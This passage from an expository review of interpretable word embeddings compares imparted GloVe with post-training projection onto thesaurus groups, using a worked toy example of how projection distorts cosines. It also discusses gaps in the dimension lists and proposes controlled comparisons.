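The paper's most direct comparison is with the projection described earlier, which uses the same thesaurus groups but applies them after training instead of during it. A word's new values are its dot products with the 300 group averages. The projection matched imparting on the interpretability score, but its accuracy on semantic analogies was 12%, compared with 80% for imparting, and its accuracy on grammatical analogies fell to 20%. Its average correlation for word similarity was 0.252, less than half of GloVe's.

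The classifier for film reviews still scored 77.3% with the projected vectors, so much of the information must have survived, and the argument for fixing the names before training is weaker than it looks. The fictional vectors for "duck", "swan" and "spoon" show how projection can preserve information but distort similarities. Suppose the average for BIRDS is (3, 1) and for UTENSILS (3, −1). The averages of large groups tend to be similar like this because they share whatever is common to most words.

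| | Original | Projected onto BIRDS and UTENSILS |
|---|---|---|
| duck | (2, 1) | (7, 5) |
| swan | (1, 2) | (5, 1) |
| spoon | (2, −1) | (5, 7) |
| cosine of duck and swan | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| cosine of duck and spoon | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The projection loses no information, since adding and subtracting the new values recovers the original vectors, but it changes which words are close together. "Duck" is now closer to "spoon" than to "swan", even though "duck" and "swan" both score higher on BIRDS than on UTENSILS and "spoon" scores higher on UTENSILS. This happens because the projection stretches the space along the direction that the two averages share, which has the same effect on the cosines as tripling the first axis. Accuracy falls on analogy and word-similarity tasks, which depend on cosines, while a classifier can partly undo the stretch by adjusting its weights.

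The drop from 80% to 12% therefore comes from this particular way of adding names, and a rotation would avoid it. One could look for the rotation of trained GloVe vectors that gives the words of each group the highest possible values on that group's dimension. Since a rotation preserves every cosine, the rotated vectors would solve the same 78.9% of analogies as GloVe. We would have to try it to know how well the 300 names would fit. If they fitted as well as with imparting, there would be little reason to retrain. The team does not report this experiment, although it notes that rotations do not affect these tests and cites a method that rotates an embedding to align one dimension with a group of words.

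### What the lists leave out

Accuracy on a test doesn't measure how well the dimensions capture distinctions that the test leaves out. The McRae norms, for instance, include colour features such as "is yellow", but Maisto dropped them from the feature task because the list of colour words was too short for a table. Emotions had no table for the same reason. The table of psychological verbs was meant to cover feelings, but Maisto couldn't use it in the feature task because the prototype descriptions contained no such verbs.

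A minimum list length excludes subjects that languages cover with few words, however important they are. People need only a few dozen colour words to describe every animal, so more work on the dictionary could not produce a list of thousands like the one for tools. Abstract nouns are plentiful, but Maisto notes that linguists disagree about how to divide them into classes, and the dictionaries depend on those classes. The general table includes frequent words of all kinds, so it holds some of the missing information, but it lacks the sorting by subject that makes the other tables easy to read.

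The tables also describe only 17,000 words, while the word2vec embedding that Maisto used covers 500,000. Maisto excluded animals that occur 100 times or fewer in the corpus from the feature test, along with the wren and the goldfinch. "Anaconda" occurs 52 times, which is enough to fill only a small part of its 1,206 body-part columns. Rare words are also a problem for trained embeddings. The imparted GloVe vocabulary includes only words that occur at least 65 times.

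For imparted GloVe, the thesaurus groups contain under 6% of the vocabulary, and the other words get their values on the named dimensions only indirectly. The embedding uses only 300 of the 566 groups extracted from Roget's Thesaurus, so even if the words in the full thesaurus cover most of the language, as the team argues, the words in these groups may not. A concept got a dimension if it had many fairly common words, whether or not it helped distinguish meanings. BiImp, the two-directional method by Şenel and colleagues, doubles the number of concepts, but people still have to supply the groups.

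People also have to decide what belongs on each list. Italian linguists tagged the nouns that Maisto used, and Maisto decided that elephants live in Africa and Asia but not in zoos. The editors of Roget's Thesaurus put "polish" under TASTE. "Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure" acknowledges that finding the basic categories of meaning is an open problem in both philosophy and linguistics, and treats the thesaurus as one attempt at it. Readers can at least see these decisions and dispute them, but a missing column is harder to notice than a doubtful one. If there is no table for colour, the descriptions of the flamingo and the crow will leave it out without looking wrong.

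Longer lists reduce the gaps but are harder to read. Sun and colleagues, who use questions as dimensions, found that accuracy stopped improving at about 3,000 questions, while the number of answers a reader must go through kept rising. In November 2026, Oda and colleagues were still looking for better compromises between accuracy and readability.

### A comparison that would measure the cost

For count tables, a fair test would start from one corpus and one parser and build five sets of vectors:

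- the seven domain tables with their original columns
- the same tables after compression
- seven random lists of the same sizes and similar word frequencies
- the general table
- dense vectors of 1,400 numbers, computed from the general table

The sorting program should produce the same number of groups each time, and the people who name the groups should not know which vectors produced them. For the feature task, researchers would set the thresholds on half of the animals, test them on the other half, and add a probe trained on the prototypes' dense vectors. Comparing the domain tables with the random lists would show how much the choice of subjects contributes. Comparing the domain tables with the dense vectors, using the probe for the feature task, would show how much fixing the dimensions hurts or helps.

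The tasks should include some that nobody had in mind when choosing the dictionaries, such as sorting emotions, colours or abstract nouns. Maisto's tables were chosen to describe animals and vehicles, so tests on animals and vehicles favour them. Someone who fixes dimensions for general use can't choose new dictionaries for every question.

Imparting has yet to be compared with a GloVe that learns from the thesaurus without naming its axes, for example through an added loss term that pulls the words of each group towards one another in any direction. Training this version, ordinary GloVe and imparted GloVe five times each would show how much scores vary by chance. If the version without named axes scored clearly higher than the imparted one, the difference would show how much naming the axes lowers scores. The rotated GloVe vectors belong in the same table, because their accuracy is known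 in advance and only their readability is in doubt.
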